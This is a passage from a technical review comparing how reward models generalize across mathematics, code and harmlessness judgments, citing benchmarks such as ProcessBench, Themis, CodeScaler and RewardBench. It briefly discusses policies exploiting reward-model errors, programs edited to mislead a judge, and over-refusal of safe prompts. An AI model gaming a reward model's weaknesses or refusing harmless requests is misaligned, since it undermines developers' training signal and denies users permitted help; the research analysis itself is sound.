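The chat reward model did worse than majority voting on all four test sets, including by 9 points on MATH500. This happened even though about half of its training data is mathematical. The mathematics reward models did better than voting on competition problems, though always choosing the best answer would have gained another 10 points on OlympiadBench.

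Larger reward models helped most on problems that required more knowledge. *AceMath* trained reward models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. More data improved models of every size on grade-school problems, but the smallest models hardly improved on OlympiadBench and the science questions. A reward model probably can't learn to recognize correct solutions without knowledge of the subject.

### Scoring the outcome or every step

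Most reward models for mathematics are one of two types. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution and learns from whether the final answer was right. A process reward model scores each step and learns from labels on the steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. If each step has a probability of 0.95, a five-step solution scores 0.77 and a twenty-step solution scores 0.36. Other researchers use the lowest step score instead.

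Step labels usually stop at the first error, because it's unclear what counts as correct after that. If a solution wrongly finds that x = 2, the next step may apply valid algebra to the wrong number.

Developers often train both types on "correct" and "wrong" labels rather than on preference pairs. Unlike pairwise training, this fixes the level of the scores, at least on the training problems. A score of 0.5 is then a natural dividing line between correct and wrong, and developers may want to keep using it on harder problems.

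### Finding the first error in harder problems

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested process reward models on 3,400 solutions written by twelve language models. The problems ranged from grade school to mathematics olympiads. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution correct. The researchers kept a solution only if three annotators agreed, and dropped about 30% of them.

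In one problem, the goal is to find the whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and gets cos 28° instead of cos 152°. The reward model has to identify the step with this error.

The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on correct ones. A model that finds the first error in 40% of flawed solutions and accepts 80% of correct ones scores 2 × 40 × 80 / (40 + 80) = 53.3. A model that accepts every solution scores zero.

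| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-o1 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B trained on human step labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that existing process reward models usually fail to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Judging solutions also gets harder, since flawed solutions average 5.3 steps on GSM8K and 8.6 on Omni-MATH, and the experts agreed less readily on the harder problems. But o1-mini, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, lost only about 11 points across the same range, so these factors probably explain only a small part of the decline.

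The Skywork-o1 result needs a different or additional explanation. Zheng and colleagues converted the model's step scores into yes-or-no judgments using the threshold that gave the best F1 on GSM8K, then used the same threshold on olympiad problems. If the model gives lower or higher scores to all steps of a hard problem, this threshold will misjudge many of them even if the model still scores good solutions above bad ones. In *AceMath*'s test, what appears to be the same model beat majority voting on OlympiadBench by almost 4 points, so it could still help to choose between solutions to problems on which its F1 was only 22.9. The threshold may not explain the whole fall in F1, because locating an error is also harder than preferring one solution to another. Choosing a new threshold for each problem set would show how much it explains.

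### Step labels estimated from final answers

The model trained on human step labels held up much better on hard problems than Math-Shepherd did. Its labels come from PRM800K, a dataset in which people judged the steps of solutions to MATH problems. Because human labels are expensive, Math-Shepherd uses estimates instead. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of completions that reach the right final answer. A share of six in eight suggests the step is good, and a share of zero suggests it is wrong.

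Zheng and colleagues argue that such labels are likely to transfer poorly because they depend on which model writes the completions. A sound first step towards a difficult proof will look wrong if that model can't finish the proof, even though a stronger model might have finished it easily. A reward model trained on these labels therefore learns partly what the first model could do, which is little help in judging steps written by another.

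Language models also reach correct answers through wrong steps, more often on harder problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from 2024 Llama and Qwen models, so the shares may well differ for current models.

The two reward models in this comparison have different base models as well as different labels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. A newer result is consistent with it, though. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trained several reward models in a shared setup and tested them on ProcessBench. The one trained on estimated step labels had a very low F1. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained elsewhere on many more step annotations, had the best overall result.

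### From easy problems to hard ones

If human labels are what matters, a developer needs to know whether labels on easy problems are enough. Clymer and colleagues found mixed results. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the question in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using the MATH dataset of mathematics problems, which are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. They trained policies and reward models on solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, then tested them on all five levels.

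To choose an answer, they mostly used weighted voting, which adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose five solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.3 each, while three give 15 and score 0.8 each. A simple majority vote would choose 12, but weighted voting chooses 15 because its scores add up to 2.4, compared with 1.5 for 12.

Weighted voting beat both majority voting and best-of-n, and its advantage over majority voting was larger on levels 4 and 5 than on the easier problems. Sun and colleagues suspect that best-of-n exploits errors in the reward model, which are less likely to change the result when many solutions vote. But weighted voting, unlike best-of-n, can change its answer when every score rises by the same amount. Adding 1 to every score in the example makes 12 win again, by 6.5 to 5.4. So if a reward model scores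 all solutions to hard problems too high, weighted voting moves closer to ordinary majority voting.

The researchers then used the easy-trained reward models for reinforcement learning. One group of policies trained only on easy problems, with rewards for correct final answers. Another trained on problems of all levels, and for the hard ones the only reward came from the step-scoring reward model. These are the percentages of test problems that the 7-billion-parameter policies solved:

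| Training data and method | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRM800K, before reinforcement learning | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| PRM800K, final answers on easy problems | 42.0 | 14.1 |
| PRM800K, reward model on all problems | 45.4 | 14.9 |
| MetaMath, before reinforcement learning | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| MetaMath, final answers on easy problems | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| MetaMath, reward model on all problems | 53.8 | 16.0 |

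Sun and colleagues emphasize that their best policy scored 34.0% on the whole test, compared with 33.0% for an earlier policy trained on all levels, but the difference is only five problems out of 500. The gains on hard problems are also small. The averages imply that about 262 of the test problems were hard, so the rise from 12.2% to 14.9% amounts to about seven problems. Training with the reward model solved only about two more hard problems than training on easy final answers did. Most of the improvement was on easy problems. The results for choosing among solutions are better evidence that a reward model can transfer from easy problems to hard ones.

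### Other sciences, medicine and law

*AceMath* included multiple-choice science questions in its test of reward models. Skywork-o1, which scores each step of a solution, beat majority voting on competition mathematics but did 4 points worse than voting on the science questions. The AceMath models beat voting on both, and the 72-billion-parameter version did so by almost 9 points on the science questions. They had an advantage because the researchers had noticed that solutions to multiple-choice questions look different from ordinary mathematical ones, and had added short solutions to 2,000 such questions to the training data.

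*VersaPRM* (2025) tried to fix the problem with broader training data. Language models wrote step-by-step solutions in many subjects and labelled the steps. The process reward model trained on this data helped choose answers outside mathematics too, but this did not show whether scoring steps was still the best approach in those subjects.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared four types of reward model. Two were scalar models, one scoring whole solutions and the other scoring steps. The other two were generative models, one checking the solution as a whole and the other checking it step by step until it found an error.

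In mathematics, with human step labels from PRM800K, the results agreed with earlier research. The scalar model that scored steps beat the one that scored outcomes, and the generative models beat both. The researchers then trained the same four types on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects, using data adapted from *VersaPRM*. The scalar outcome model did about as well as the scalar step model, while the generative step model did worst and the generative outcome model did best overall.

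The generative outcome model also did best on a separate set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exam questions, both generative models clearly beat the scalar ones. The generative models also seemed to depend less on broad training data. When Lee and colleagues trained each model on a single subject instead of all 14, the scalar models got much worse and the generative ones only slightly worse. However, the generative outcome model takes over 100 times as long per solution as a scalar model.

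### Why step scoring lost its advantage

Lee and colleagues give several explanations. The first is that longer solutions give a step-by-step checker more chances to reject a correct step. If the checker wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps and its errors are independent, it accepts a correct five-step solution 86% of the time and a correct twenty-step solution 54% of the time. More generally, they prove that, under their assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps for step-scoring models but stays below a fixed limit for outcome models.

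On MMLU-Pro, step-scoring models lost more accuracy than outcome models as solutions got longer. If length were the main problem, step-scoring models should improve least over majority voting in subjects with long solutions. That pattern is clear for the generative step model, where the correlation between average length and improvement was −0.61, but not for the scalar step model, where it was −0.06. Lee and colleagues also report that it hardly mattered whether they used the lowest step score, the average, the product or the last one. Errors shouldn't build up in an average as they do in a product, so compounding errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the scalar model.

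Another explanation is noisy labels. Outside mathematics, a language model with 70 billion parameters labelled the steps, because experts in law or medicine would have cost too much. To test the effect of wrong labels, the researchers flipped some of the human labels in the mathematics data. The scalar step model got much worse, but the generative one was fairly robust.

The generative step model seems to have had a different problem. To train it, Lee and colleagues had a language model write out checks of many solutions, and kept a check only if its verdicts matched the step labels. A check of a long solution has more verdicts that can disagree with the labels, so this filter removed mostly long solutions. As a result, the model learned from solutions much shorter than those in the test. It tended to help less in subjects where this mismatch was greater, with a correlation of −0.63. But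 when the researchers improved the labels or relaxed the filter, more solutions survived, yet neither the mismatch nor the results improved much. The mismatch is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

It also isn't clear that the subject matter was responsible, because the questions in the other subjects had a different format and their step labels came from a language model instead of people. Step scoring might keep its advantage in medicine if doctors labelled the steps. Testing this would require collecting such labels, or training the mathematics models on labels from the same language model.

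### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Step-scoring models also have trouble with solutions that contain an error but still reach the right answer. Lee and colleagues describe these as recoveries, in which a language model makes a mistake, notices it and corrects it. Step-scoring models learn from labels that stop at the first error, so they are never trained on recoveries. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions have a wrong step and a right answer. Step-scoring models did particularly badly on these, and larger ones did even worse, while larger outcome models did better.

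Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the reward model is for. The 15.3% is 521 of 3,400 solutions, exactly the number in which Zheng and colleagues' experts found an error despite a correct final answer. *ProcessBench* gives a reward model credit for finding that error, but Lee and colleagues' test counts rejecting the same solution as a mistake because the final answer is right. Some of these solutions may correct the error, while in others two errors may cancel out or a guess may succeed. The labels don't distinguish between these cases.

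A developer who only wants the right answer to an exam question should prefer the outcome model. A developer who uses the scores for training may not, because rewarding right answers alone also rewards the faulty reasoning behind some of them. An outcome model may still take the reasoning into account. When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps of these solutions with steps from other solutions, the outcome models became much less accurate, so they were not just recognizing the right answer.

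*PRIME* (2026) tests for both a correct final answer and reasoning consistent with that answer. Eighteen experts labelled about 2,530 solutions in mathematics and engineering on these two criteria. *PRIME* also proposes a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a policy only when its solution meets both.

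## General reward models judging code

A program, like a solution to a mathematics problem, can read well and still be wrong, even because of a single character. *CODESCALER* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a string of digits represents a row of balls, with 1 for black and 0 for white. The program must return the smallest number of swaps between neighbors needed to move all the black balls to the right.

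The correct program reads the string from left to right. It counts the black balls it has passed, and at each white ball it adds that count to the total, because each of those black balls has to move past the white one. For 100 it returns 2. The wrong program does the same from right to left, so it counts the moves needed to bring the black balls to the left. For 100 it returns 0. Both return 1 for 101, so a test with only that input would not reveal the mistake. Changing the 0 in the correct program's check for white balls to a 1 makes it give the same answers as the wrong program on every input.

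CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues' reward model for code, gave the correct program a score of 3.97 and the wrong one 7.53. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores imply a 97% probability that the wrong program is better. The wrong program is 2.4 times as long and has comments explaining nearly every step. Extra length seems to be a common cause of CodeScaler's errors. Among the programs it scored highest for each problem, those that failed their tests were on average 28% longer than those that passed.

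### Why developers don't just run the program

Running both programs on 100 would have settled the matter. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) give several reasons why developers may still want a reward model. Tests need a program that can run on its own, but most real code depends on other packages or on the rest of its project. Tests usually check only what a program returns, but developers also care about speed, memory use, readability and security. Running times can be measured, but the measurements are noisy unless the environment is tightly controlled.

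Someone also has to write the tests. Language models can do this, but their tests may miss important cases. In one problem that Zhu and colleagues examined, a program has to count the ways to plant a flowerbed for any n from 3 to 30. The generated tests stop at n = 9. A naive program that tries every possibility passes them all because it follows only about 33,000 branches at n = 9. At n = 30 there are roughly 10¹⁷ branches, so the program would not finish in time.

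### Judging more than correctness

Paul and colleagues built a benchmark of about 8,900 preference pairs in eight programming languages. Each pair tests one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Some pairs come from existing datasets, such as submissions to programming contests where users submitted a faulty program and later fixed it. Others come from GitHub, where developers share code and record each change as a "commit". The code after the commit is the chosen answer and the code before it is the rejected one.

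To make these labels more reliable, the researchers used only commits that project maintainers had accepted and not later reversed. Several language models then checked that each commit had one clear purpose. The researchers also prompted a language model to write a request that either version of the code could plausibly answer.

The researchers also trained their own reward models, Themis-RM, on more than 350,000 pairs covering the same criteria and languages. These are the pairwise accuracies of some of the models they tested:

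| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene 70B (general) | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Nemotron 70B (general) | 88.8 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| Skywork-V2 8B (general) | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| AceMath 72B (mathematics) | 84.8 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 56.2 |
| AceCodeRM 32B (code) | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |
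| CodeScaler 8B (code) | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| Themis-RM 0.6B (code) | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Themis-RM 8B (code) | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Themis-RM 32B (code) | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |

Athene and Skywork rank about three-quarters of the readability and security pairs correctly, so Paul and colleagues go too far in concluding that existing reward models are largely unusable for judging anything except correctness. Their conclusion is fair for AceMath and AceCodeRM, which are near or below chance on several criteria. All of the existing models have trouble judging speed.

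Generative reward models did worse than scalar ones. R3 14B, for example, averaged 45.4%. Paul and colleagues attribute the gap to the coarseness of written ratings. Ties may also count as errors here, as they do on RewardMATH, which would explain why R3 14B scored below chance.

Themis-RM had two advantages over the general models. First, the researchers told it which criterion to apply, which the request itself barely indicates. This mattered only slightly, since a version trained and tested without these instructions averaged 87.9%, compared with 89.8% for the standard 8-billion-parameter model. The larger advantage was its training data. About 127,000 of its training pairs are commits collected in the same way as the benchmark's, though from earlier dates and different projects. It also learned from the training sets of several contest datasets that the benchmark uses. Its scores therefore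 measure how well a reward model can judge familiar kinds of code, while the general models' scores measure how well chat training transfers.

### Contest programs and real commits

The correctness scores combine pairs of very different difficulty. HumanEvalPack consists of short programming exercises with manually inserted bugs, and older benchmarks such as RewardBench rely on it. RunBugRun consists of contest programs.

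| Reward model | HumanEvalPack | RunBugRun | GitHub commits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene 70B | 98.9 | 85.0 | 79.9 |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 98.9 | 84.9 | 77.5 |
| AceMath 72B | 99.2 | 86.3 | 58.1 |
| AceCodeRM 32B | 97.9 | 70.6 | 43.2 |
| Themis-RM 8B | 98.6 | 89.5 | 89.3 |

HumanEvalPack is too easy to reveal differences between these models. On commits, the general models did much better than AceMath and AceCodeRM. AceMath slightly beat both general models on contest programs, which suggests that its math training carries over to short algorithms but not to ordinary software. General preference data may prepare a reward model better for ordinary software than narrow training on problems with checkable answers.

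Paul and colleagues also argue that most reward models can't tell a partly correct program from a slightly better one. On a set designed to test this, Skywork scored 37.8% and Themis-RM 32B scored 89.2%. But the set has only 37 pairs, and Skywork ranked 14 of them correctly, which isn't clearly different from guessing.

### Leaving out criteria

To find out whether learning one criterion helps with the others, Paul and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each criterion separately. Skywork, a general model of the same size, is included here for comparison:

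| Trained on | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| Speed only | 74.9 | 82.7 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 |
| Memory only | 70.0 | 67.8 | 83.7 | 56.3 | 68.7 |
| Readability only | 76.6 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 67.7 |
| Security only | 78.7 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 87.3 |
| General preferences (Skywork) | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |

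On average, these models were 83% accurate on the criterion they had trained on and 67% accurate on the others. Paul and colleagues call this strong generalization because it is better than most existing reward models achieve. But Skywork scored higher in 17 of the 20 cases where a model was tested on a criterion it hadn't trained on, so learning to judge one aspect of code seems to be a poor substitute for broad preference data.

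The researchers also report that correctness transfers better to the other criteria than the reverse. In the raw scores, however, the model trained on correctness averages 66.7% on the other four criteria, while the models trained on those four average 75.0% on correctness. The scores on correctness may be higher just because it is easier to judge, since many of its pairs are ranked correctly by almost every model.

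Training on all the criteria together worked much better, raising accuracy on readability from 71.1% with readability pairs alone to 86.1%. Training a separate model on each criterion and then merging their weights gave an average accuracy of only 77.1%. The researchers suspect that the separate models had very different score scales, which the pairwise loss does little to prevent. A constant offset would cancel out within each pair, so the more likely problem is that some models had much wider gaps between their scores and dominated the merged model.

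### Leaving out programming languages

Most reward models scored similarly across the eight languages, though the pairs differ too much between languages for a precise comparison. Only about 1% of the C pairs test speed, the hardest criterion, compared with 32% of the C++ pairs. This may be why Skywork scored 84.7% on C and 77.5% on C++.

A controlled experiment is more informative. Paul and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 50,000 pairs each, either in all eight languages or in only one:

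| Test language | Trained on all eight | Trained on Python | Trained on Java | Skywork-V2 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 85.2 | 86.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |
| JavaScript | 83.6 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 79.9 |
| Java | 87.1 | 73.5 | 87.9 | 84.5 |
| C | 84.6 | 72.1 | 80.3 | 84.7 |
| C++ | 83.6 | 69.8 | 79.6 | 77.5 |
| C# | 82.9 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| Go | 88.0 | 72.6 | 75.4 | 81.6 |

The Python-trained model generalized well to JavaScript, and to Ruby, where it scored about 84%. It scored 12 to 16 points lower on the other five languages than on Python. Python, JavaScript and Ruby are dynamically typed, so programmers don't have to declare whether a variable holds a number, text or something else. The other five are statically typed, which means variable types are checked before the program runs. The Java-trained model did better than the Python-trained one on every statically typed language.

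The differences between languages are not small for the Python-trained model, although Paul and colleagues describe them as small for all of these models. It also scored about 8 to 13 points lower than Skywork in all five statically typed languages. A developer who wants to judge C++ code may therefore be better off with a general reward model than with one trained only on Python. Training on all eight languages avoided this problem with almost no loss of performance in Python.

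### Did learning to judge code improve chat?

CodeScaler seems to show transfer in the opposite direction, from code to other domains. On RM-Bench, it scored higher than Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on chat and mathematics as well as code. Zhu and colleagues found this surprising because they had trained it only on code.

However, they didn't start from an ordinary language model. They started from Skywork's reward model, which had already learned general preferences, and trained it further on code. The smaller versions of CodeScaler also started from Skywork models of the same size. The table shows accuracy before and after the extra training:

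| Size | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B | 69.6 → 74.4 | 71.4 → 74.7 | 72.3 → 73.1 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| 4B | 78.2 → 80.4 | 73.6 → 79.0 | 74.4 → 76.3 | 95.7 → 95.8 |
| 8B | 80.6 → 83.0 | 75.0 → 79.9 | 73.6 → 76.9 | 96.5 → 96.4 |

Most of CodeScaler's ability to judge chat therefore comes from Skywork's training. This fits the results of Razin and colleagues, whose models trained on mathematics performed at chance level outside it. The extra training can explain only the gains of 2 to 5 points in chat and 3 to 5 in mathematics. These gains appear at all three model sizes, so they are probably not a fluke.

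Oddly, mathematics improved more than code at every size. This may be because the code pairs taught the model to rely less on style. Both programs in a pair usually came from the same policy, and tests determined which one was correct, so polish was a less useful cue. The 8-billion-parameter model improved most on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Its score rose from 67.0% to 71.8% on those pairs, but by only 0.7 points on the easy pairs. About 30% of the training examples also included a program written for a different problem, which may have taught the model to check whether an answer fits the request. Giving Skywork the same amount of extra training on other subjects would help show whether code has any special value.

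The extra training didn't help with the wider range of code in Paul and colleagues' benchmark, where CodeScaler averaged 79.1% and Skywork 80.0%. But it helped on pairs of programs edited to mislead a judge, where CodeScaler was about 73% accurate and Skywork about 57%.

### Reward models compared with running tests

Where tests are available, Zhu and colleagues could compare the two kinds of reward directly. They trained policies with reinforcement learning on 24,000 programming problems, using either test results or a reward model's scores. A policy earned the test reward only if its program passed every test. These are the percentages of programs that were correct, averaged over four benchmarks:

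| Reward used in training | 8B policy | 14B policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM 7B | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Running the tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler 8B | 38.6 | 43.4 |

The general reward model improved both policies, but much less than the tests did. CodeScaler did better than the tests, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its finer-grained scores. If all eight programs written for a problem fail, the tests give each the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. CodeScaler can still give the highest score to the program that is closest to correct.

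CodeScaler still needed tests to label its training pairs, which came from the same 24,000 problems. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version on problems with machine-generated tests, then used it to train a policy on a third set of problems. That policy scored 28.2% on CodeContests and 11.6% on CodeForces, two of the four benchmarks. Training with the third set's own tests instead gave 29.4% and 13.2%. The reward model's advantage on these benchmarks therefore seems to depend on having good tests at some earlier point.

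Some of CodeScaler's lead over Skywork comes from how Zhu and colleagues handled broken programs. They gave a reward of 0 to any program with a syntax error and converted the other scores with ln(1 + e^score), which is always positive. A score of 5 becomes 5.01 and a score of −2 becomes 0.13. Without the conversion, a valid program with a score of −2 would get a lower reward than a broken one. The level of the scores still matters, because valid programs with scores far below zero get hardly more reward than broken ones. Giving Skywork the same treatment raised the 8B policy's average from 29.3% to 32.0%, which closed a bit less than a third of the gap to CodeScaler.

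Reward models can also choose among finished programs. On LiveCodeBench, a method that writes its own tests and picks the program that passes the most tests solved 43.6% of the problems, while picking with Skywork solved 37.7%. Zhu and colleagues describe CodeScaler as comparable to the test-writing method and ten times faster, at 0.31 seconds per problem compared with 3.20. These times exclude writing the candidate programs, which both methods require, so the overall speedup is smaller.

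Paul and colleagues also used real test results to check whether reward models could find correct programs. They collected 40 programs for each contest problem and counted a success when the ten with the highest scores included a fully correct one. In Python, Themis-RM 8B and CodeScaler both succeeded about 96% of the time and Skywork 91%. Athene 70B, which had the best average of any general model on the pairwise benchmark, succeeded only 29% of the time. Choosing ten programs at random would succeed at least 25% of the time if every problem had at least one correct program. A developer choosing a reward model by pairwise accuracy could therefore have picked one that was nearly useless for this task.

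### Changes to whole projects

Much of programming is changing existing projects rather than writing short programs. The commits in Paul and colleagues' benchmark are closer to this work than contest problems are, but each changes only one file. Themis-RM was trained only on code samples of up to 4,096 tokens, so a change that depends on several long files could differ from its training data in both length and content.

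In issue resolution, a model has to find the cause of a reported problem and edit the relevant files so that the change works with the rest of the project. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of reinforcement learning for programming, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) consider running the project's tests the most faithful reward for this work. These tests take a lot of computing resources to run, so some systems use substitutes that need less. SWE-RL, for example, rewards similarity to a reference solution, which could penalize a fix that works in a different way. DeepSWE trains on test results and uses a learned model only to choose among finished changes.

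Masud and colleagues recommend using learned scores to supplement tests rather than replace them. For shorter programs, they describe a method that rewards a policy for good reasoning only if its program has passed the tests. The reward model can then influence which correct program the policy learns to write, but it can't reward a wrong program for being well presented.

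## Harmlessness judgments on new harms and borderline requests

For most requests in ordinary chat data, such as those for programs, recipes or summaries, an answer is better than a refusal, and the fuller answer is usually preferred. But if someone asks how to hurt a neighbor, a refusal is better, and the more complete and accurate an answer is, the worse it is. This is an extreme criterion shift, because a quality that made answers better in training now makes them worse.

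A reward model can make two opposite mistakes when judging harmlessness. It can prefer an answer that helps with something harmful, perhaps because that kind of harm never came up in its training data. It can also prefer a refusal when the request only sounds dangerous, which researchers call over-refusal. A model that always prefers refusals never makes the first mistake, so testing for only one can be misleading.

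### Training on one criterion and testing on the other

Bai and colleagues measured this conflict at Anthropic in 2022. For helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked an assistant for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. Crowdworkers collecting harmlessness data tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful answer, which was then labeled as the rejected one. Reward models trained on only one kind of data scored far below chance on the other, meaning they usually scored the rejected answer higher.

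Mixing the data largely solved the problem. Bai and colleagues varied the share of harmlessness pairs from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, keeping the total at 42,000 pairs, and found that one reward model could learn both criteria. Larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. Giving the harmlessness pairs ten times as much weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that the reward models may first identify the type of request and then apply the matching criterion, and that larger models may do this better.

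*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) repeated part of this experiment on Anthropic's data. It also tested the reward models on adversarial prompts, written to draw out harmful answers, each with one safe and one harmful answer:

| Trained on | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs | Adversarial prompts where the harmful answer scored higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness | 49.5% | 3.7% |
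| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The model trained on harmlessness scored at chance on helpfulness here rather than far below it, so how strongly the two goals conflict seems to depend on the setup. The model trained on both still scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time.

The paper's explanation is that the reward model isn't told whether annotators were judging helpfulness or harmlessness. If it can't infer this from the request, pairwise training teaches it to rank answers by their average percentile on the two criteria. Suppose a harmful answer is more helpful than 95% of answers and more harmless than 20%, while a refusal is more helpful than 10% and more harmless than 90%. The averages are 57.5% and 50%, so the model scores the harmful answer higher. In practice, the criterion can often be inferred from the request, which is presumably why the combined model did much better than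 the one trained on helpfulness alone.

The paper's remedy is to train reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. The range tends to be wide where the two criteria disagree, so subtracting a penalty for wide ranges lowers the scores of such answers. The best version scored the harmful answer higher on 13.4% of the adversarial prompts, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%.

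Another option is to train two reward models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta did this for its chat models, and compares the results with two outside reward models:

| Reward model | Meta safety | Meta helpfulness | Anthropic harmlessness | Anthropic helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's safety model | 64.5 | 56.2 | 74.7 | 55.4 |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 62.8 | 63.2 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
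| Open Assistant | 53.4 | 53.8 | 68.4 | 67.7 |
| SteamSHP-XL | 43.8 | 52.8 | 34.2 | 66.8 |

SteamSHP-XL shows the reversal clearly, scoring 66.8% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 34.2% on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. Meta's helpfulness model did almost as well on safety as Meta's safety model. About half of the helpfulness model's training data came from Meta's safety data and public datasets, so this is more evidence that one model can learn both criteria. The safety model's advantage was larger on pairs where annotators called one answer significantly better (94.3% against 89.9%).

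Using two reward models also requires a rule for combining their scores. Meta used the safety score if someone had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold flagged 55% of the unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. Because the threshold is fixed, the rule depends on the absolute values of the safety scores as well as their ranking.

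### Measuring both mistakes

RewardBench's 740 safety pairs test for both. Some come from XSTest, which *RewardAnything* (2025) describes as 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, plus 200 matched unsafe prompts. RewardBench uses all 250 safe prompts, with an answer as the better response, and 154 of the unsafe ones, with a refusal as the better response. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, tested dozens of reward models on these pairs, and *CARMO* (2024) reports results for general language models prompted to judge. These are the accuracies in percent:

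| Model | Dangerous requests | Offensive requests | Unsafe XSTest prompts | Safe XSTest prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArmoRM 8B | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| Starling 34B | 84.0 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 93.6 |
| UltraRM 13B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 66.2 | 94.8 |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 81.0 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 73.5 | 90.5 | 83.8 | 98.0 |

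UltraRM scored the harmful answer higher for 82 of the 100 dangerous requests, and Qwen scored a refusal higher for 146 of the 250 safe prompts. UltraRM's published safety average, 54.3%, is close to chance because the model fairly consistently scored compliance higher, which was right for the safe prompts and wrong for most of the others. Lambert and colleagues attribute this pattern to training that focused on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety.

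Newer reward models prefer refusals much more reliably. RewardBench 2, the 2025 successor to RewardBench, pairs each of its 450 safety prompts with one refusal and three answers that comply. Malik and colleagues list the 21 best models overall, which picked the refusal 88 to 97% of the time. Dedicated reward models from the Skywork family scored up to 96.9%, while Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as judges, scored 89.5% and 88.1%. However, a reward model that preferred every refusal would score 100%, so the test does not seem to measure over-refusal.

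*RM-Bench* (2024) is more useful for detecting excessive refusal, because half of its safety test consists of harmless prompts from XSTest. Zhu and colleagues reported 96.5% on the whole safety test for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. If the two halves count equally, the model must have scored at least 93% on each, so it rarely preferred refusing a harmless request or answering a harmful one. But XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained newer models on similar prompts.

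*RMB* (2024) uses prompts from real users and covers 12 harmlessness scenarios and 37 helpfulness scenarios. Unlike a single safety score, results for each harmlessness scenario could show a developer which kinds of harm a reward model judges badly.

Some evaluations make the task easier than it would be in use. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives its judges one set of instructions for XSTest's unsafe prompts, which requires a refusal, and another for the safe ones, which requires a response. The judges only have to recognize a good refusal or a good answer. They don't have to decide which one the request calls for, which is what makes borderline requests hard.

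### How alarming words cause both mistakes

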